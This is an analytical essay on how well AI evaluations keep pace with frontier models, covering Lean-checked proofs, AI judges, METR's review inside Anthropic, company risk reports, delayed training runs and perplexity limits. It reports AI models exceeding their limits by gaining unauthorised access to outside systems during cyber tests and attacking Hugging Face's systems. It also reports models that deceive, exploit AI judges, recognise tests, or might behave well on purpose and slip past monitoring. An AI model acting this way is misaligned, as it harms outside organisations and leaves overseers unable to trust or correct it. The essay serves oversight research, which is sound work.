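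The models in that study are old now, and games are a rough substitute for real oversight. But for the same gap in ability, the overseer's chances of success varied widely by task. Similarly, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that checking a model's work one step at a time does well in mathematics, where someone can verify each step, but that the open-ended work of agents often has no such steps.

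### Machine-checked mathematics

People can sometimes judge work beyond their own abilities, and mathematics provides the best example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

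The volunteers could check the proof because they had an exact statement of what it should establish. That statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

They also had a small program they could trust, the kernel, which applies fixed rules of logic to each step. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Several checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

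The kernel only checks that each step follows the rules, which doesn't require understanding the proof or being able to find one. A cleverer or more persuasive AI therefore has no better chance of getting a false proof past it. In this field, evaluators can keep up with a system that is far better at mathematics than they are.

AI has also made the preparation much faster. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and filled about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines in 11 days. Premise 2, that tests take time to build and run, is weakest in this case.

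A formal check can still mislead people who haven't read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

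Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. Xena reports that one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

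Nobody has written a comparable statement for a model's intentions. To prove that a model will never deceive its developers, someone would need an exact definition of deception and a formal description of every situation the model might face, including the people in it. If the definition left out one kind of deception, a valid proof would give false confidence. Even with a perfect statement, someone would have to prove it about billions of numbers that training produced without any accompanying argument. Alpöge and Claude produced their proof in a form that a computer could check, but training doesn't produce models in such a form.

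Formal checking can still narrow the evaluation gap for some of a model's work. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended. A customer could ask an AI for a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, then rely on the specified properties whatever the AI's motives. But the proof wouldn't show how the same AI would behave when giving advice or running a project.

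### Using AI to evaluate AI

For most judgements about aims and open-ended work, evaluators have nothing like Lean's kernel, so they increasingly use other AI models. The main argument for this is that AI evaluators improve along with the models they judge. Larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but according to research that Elasky and colleagues cite, they are also better critics. AI evaluators can also work on a scale that people can't. The AuditBench study ran 16 audits for each combination of model and set of tools, which comes to more than 11,000 audits.

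Anthropic has also had AI agents act as researchers and train models to correct common failings, such as deception and flattery. It reports that the agents' method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic chose this task partly because success can be measured, so the result doesn't show that AI can decide what to measure. METR found AI less reliable at designing evaluations.

The main objection to AI evaluators is that they may share the faults of the models they judge. Elasky and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own. If a company's older model helps audit the next one, both may have learned the same bad habit from similar training, so the older model may miss it.

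Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Suppose each judge misses 10% of faulty answers. If their errors were independent, three judges would all miss only one faulty answer in 1,000. But if half of each judge's misses came from a blind spot they all shared, about 5% of faulty answers would get past any number of judges. Carro and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Voting weighted by confidence raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the tested ways of combining AI judges significantly improved theirs, even with more judges.

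Discussion among similar AI judges could make things worse. Outnumbered judges switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. In more varied groups, the pattern reversed, which is a reason to use evaluators from different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's leading public models. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so models from different companies may still share some faults.

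Models may also learn to exploit an AI judge. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another study they cite, training through debate led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. AI judges can apparently improve training even when they aren't reliable enough to certify the result.

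The faults an AI evaluator shares with the model it evaluates matter much less when people can check its findings. If an automated auditor points to faulty training examples, as one might have done for Opus 4.6's Russian answers, researchers can read the examples themselves. They have little to check if it finds nothing, but they could estimate how often it misses faults by testing it on positive controls, which are models with planted faults.

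## Assessments and decisions inside AI companies

AI companies don't know what faults their newest models have, so their evaluators can't check a verdict against a known answer, as they could if researchers had planted the fault. The public evidence from inside companies is a handful of cases, nearly all from 2026 and from Anthropic or OpenAI. These cases include details that experiments can't supply, such as how long a real review took and what the company did with the result. But the companies decided how much to publish, and there are too few cases to show how often assessments go wrong.

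### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a person-year of work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and research efficiency, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It also held about 15 interviews. According to thezvi, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases.

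METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

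There are good reasons for that wider range. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Lewis's objection to scales without equal units applies here too, because a point near the top of an index may be easier to gain than one lower down.

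METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Other signs of acceleration are harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. Individual productivity can be a poor guide to a company's progress. If AI does half the work in a project 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had tried to estimate the effect of AI on productivity from public figures. Anthropic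 had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good as the old, but others at METR disagreed.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers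 how to go faster.

Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Thezvi infers that METR had a stronger case than it could print. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

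### What the acceleration means for evaluators

If time horizons were doubling every seven months and progress became 1.9 times as fast, they would double every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months METR measured on its own tasks. Evaluators with a twofold safety margin would then have 3.7 months instead of seven to find a warning sign and act on it. If progress became 1.3 to 3 times as fast, METR's wider range, they would have between 2.3 and 5.4 months.

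METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out 113 days later. That is also about 3.7 months, so the delay alone would have used up a twofold margin. In the meantime, Anthropic finished training two more models, which The Indian Express lists under the codenames Model 3 (completed in August or September) and Model 4 (September or October). The estimate of the speed-up was much more current, because it included unreleased models and METR published it a week after its access ended.

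Thezvi points out that without those unreleased models, one could argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae says METR's figure was higher because METR included newer models. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

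The share that METR credits to AI matters because, if AI is the main cause, each better model may leave evaluators less time to test its successor. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Uncertainty about the speed-up has already led to a dispute. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, defined as doubling the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report, it decided that the model had not. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that Anthropic couldn't say so with confidence. The disagreement is partly about which model to count, because METR's estimate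 is for Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. But even for a single model, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is above 2. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed when in that kind of doubt.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic had published its own assessment on 14 August, in a 186-page report that covered models up to 15 July. These included Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so events outside the planned tests helped to change the rating. An Anthropic assessment from earlier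 in 2026 had called the risk "very low" but higher than before.

In its case for "low", Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If it is wrong about this, it thinks monitoring, sandboxes and human code review would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

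Several layers provide much less protection if one mistake can defeat them all. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that a model may be better at acting covertly than the company believes. If so, the first layer has failed, and the same model might also have behaved well in the alignment tests on purpose and might know how to get past the monitoring. Multiplying together each layer's chance of failure would therefore make the total risk look far smaller than it is.

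Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind it. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and internal systems. Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. After seeing the private data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

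The report also disclosed failures unrelated to the difficulty of testing. Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed. According to ai.rud.is, this led Anthropic to revise its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses other lapses, including training that put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which can make that reasoning less useful for detecting misalignment.

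Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders would otherwise know little about it. Judging companies by the number of failures they admit would make one that disclosed less look safer.

### What METR found wanting

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than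 the public evidence suggested.

This reason for low risk, limited capability, gets weaker with every new model, whereas alignment training might continue to work as models improve. Capability therefore has to be measured again each time, and an assessment that was right about the models of 15 July is only weak evidence about Model 4.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

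METR had more information for its November review of the report's section on automated research, because the review was part of its eleven-week study inside the company. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Better access may not explain the whole difference between the two reviews, since they cover different subjects. Still, someone would need internal data on research speed to question Anthropic's claim that progress hadn't doubled.

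In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The report relied on weak survey evidence and material that wasn't public. Anthropic then planned revisions, and METR updated its review to cover them, which suggests that outside criticism can improve a company's argument. But Anthropic had already tested the more capable Mythos Preview by the time METR published, so the criticism helped with the next report more than with the decision to use Opus 4.6.

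In both May and October, METR's main complaint was about the evidence rather than about danger from the models. A company can be right that a risk is low without having shown it. That does no harm while the risk stays low, but when the risk rises, a method that can't distinguish low risk from high will keep producing the same result.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

At least one set of tests came in time to change a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

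OpenAI's decision is direct evidence against the strongest version of premise 4, that decisions cannot wait for better tests. The company was preparing to go public and had strong competitors, yet it gave up a planned release because of a propensity test result, the hardest kind of result to obtain. The case also shows that alignment tests can find problems that no one planted.

However, the tests caught a model whose faults were visible, and they might have missed one that concealed the same faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its better test results may well reflect a real improvement. But it also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, so those results need more checking than the earlier bad ones did. The cancelled release also does not show that OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra before staff started to use it.

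OpenAI's handling of the original Astra shows how a company can act on an inconclusive result. In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This approach avoids having to prove that a model lacks an ability, because doubt is enough to trigger the precautions.

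Another of OpenAI's pauses was a response to an attack by its agents on systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down. The pause shows that a company can stop training when it wants to, but because it came after the harm, it doesn't show that tests gave OpenAI warning.

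OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. If OpenAI enforces it, the decision will come when it matters most for AI research, rather than at release.

### Incidents that Anthropic found late

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evidence had existed for months before anyone looked at it. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a fourth incident.

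Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A scan of the set revealed the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

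Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. The transcript was in its records by then, but the company didn't find the incident until about six months after the release. It might have released the model even if it had known about the incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the first incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two tendencies that the company had already described in system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic therefore knew about these tendencies but didn't know that they had already affected outsiders.

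The evaluators had a revealing result, but they needed a complete list of the tests that had internet access and a person or system to read the transcripts. Harder or more realistic tests wouldn't have helped here. Premise 2 concerns the time it takes to build and run tests, but reading the results also takes time, and there are more results to read as companies run more agents.

AI can do much of this reading. After the discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

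Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all four. The four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incident. Anthropic could get a better estimate of the search's detection rate by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

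The lags in these cases range from a week to almost a year. The last column shows how much time horizons would grow during each lag if they doubled every 3.6 months.

| Case at Anthropic | Lag | Growth in time horizons during the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the classifiers, until Anthropic noticed it | 11 months | 8.3-fold |
| Incident of January 2026, until Anthropic found it | about 7 months | 3.8-fold |
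| Models of 15 July, until METR published its review | 3.7 months | 2-fold |
| End of METR's access, until it published the speed-up | 1 week | 1.05-fold |

The two longest lags come from failures to notice something, and better records and routine checks could shorten such lags without any advance in the science of evaluation. For the July models, the lag came instead from the weeks of access and analysis METR needed to reach its view.

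### Measures that improve the evidence

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants laws to require both such evaluators and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a separate arrangement, but they are the best available guide to what such access can achieve. METR learned that progress was faster than the public report implied, and it could include models that no customer had seen in its assessment. Anthropic also found an incident while preparing transcripts to share with METR, before METR had read any of them.

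Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot in less time. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. This work suits short visits because a successful attack is easy to verify. It also tests the part of Anthropic's safety argument that has to hold if the company is wrong about its models' aims.

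Access still depends on what the companies agree to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, Anthropic signed its agreement for METR to study the incidents around the time the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. A company that can choose its evaluators and redact their findings has a lot of influence over what the public learns, even if it never asks them to change a conclusion. A regulator with a right to the full text could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything that helps competitors. Thezvi supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the material.

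Assessing companies at regular intervals would cover models that a test at release would miss. Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2, so a rule that applied only to releases might never have led to an assessment of it. METR argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Later that year, METR (2025) announced that it would work towards periodic assessments of whole companies and combine them into a picture of the industry. The OECD roadmap also favours continued testing, but the voluntary agreements it describes don't by themselves give evaluators a right to see internal models.

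Regular assessments can miss new models that a company trains between the dates they cover. Models 3 and 4, for example, came after the August report's cut-off. Evaluators who stay in the company could notice such models without waiting for the next report, which is a good reason to combine the two approaches.

Better-designed tests would also help. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan writes that Anthropic's advice to other developers includes checking AI graders against human experts and testing long conversations, since people often extract harmful information gradually. The same post shows that safety measures can conflict. After its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. The pause protects outsiders, but while it lasts the company learns less about how its models behave online.

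### Measures that buy time

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining had been due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI quotes him calling six weeks "substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

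Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, known for the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is so small partly because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic while the large training run is delayed. It comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but even ten times the estimate would be less than a month.

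The delay may give evaluators more than two or three extra days, because they get up to six more weeks to study existing models before they have to evaluate one built on the new pretraining run. Six weeks is enough for several ordinary METR evaluations or about half of the acceleration study. The extra time helps less if Anthropic uses it to make its existing models more capable by other means, since evaluators would then have to test the improved models too.

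Outsiders can't easily confirm Anthropic's delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no one outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough. Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it had put off a training run "for more than a month", so the announcement was less new than the headlines suggested. The blogger accepts that the schedule probably did change, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could verify the dates and the reasons for ending the delay.

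Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 9% in 14 days, so the wait does little to slow progress. But unlike a delay in public release, it gives evaluators a chance to test a model before Anthropic uses it to build the next one. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an ordinary evaluation, which might just fit within the 14 days.

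Two weeks is far too short for an assessment like METR's, which took eleven. Amodei has asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which could be long enough. A legal requirement would also matter because Anthropic's rule is an experiment that it can end, and because the company decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that a separate Anthropic compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

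thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection. Amodei's approach assumes that careful operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. That seems right for misconfigured tests, unread transcripts and gaps in filters. It is much less clear for the lack of an upper bound on a model's abilities, where six weeks of careful work might leave evaluators with the same uncertainty as before.

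In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP found some preparation justified, though it considers the likely size and risks of any acceleration in AI research poorly understood. A coordinated slowdown would remove much of the competitive pressure behind premise 4, but it would require some agreed measure of when to slow down.

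OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a measure on 30 November. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

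exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight words. Better predictions lower perplexity.

Evaluators can calculate perplexity quickly from a fixed body of text, without building a simulated office or paying experts to complete month-long tasks. Using it could therefore shorten the assessment lag considerably. But nobody has established what level of perplexity corresponds to the ability to break into a hardened network or automate research, so evaluators would still need other tests to interpret a perplexity limit.

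Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last point makes sense because reinforcement learning can make a model better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could even let its model's predictions get worse while its task performance improved. To detect this sandbagging by the developer, evaluators would have to go back to testing the model on tasks.
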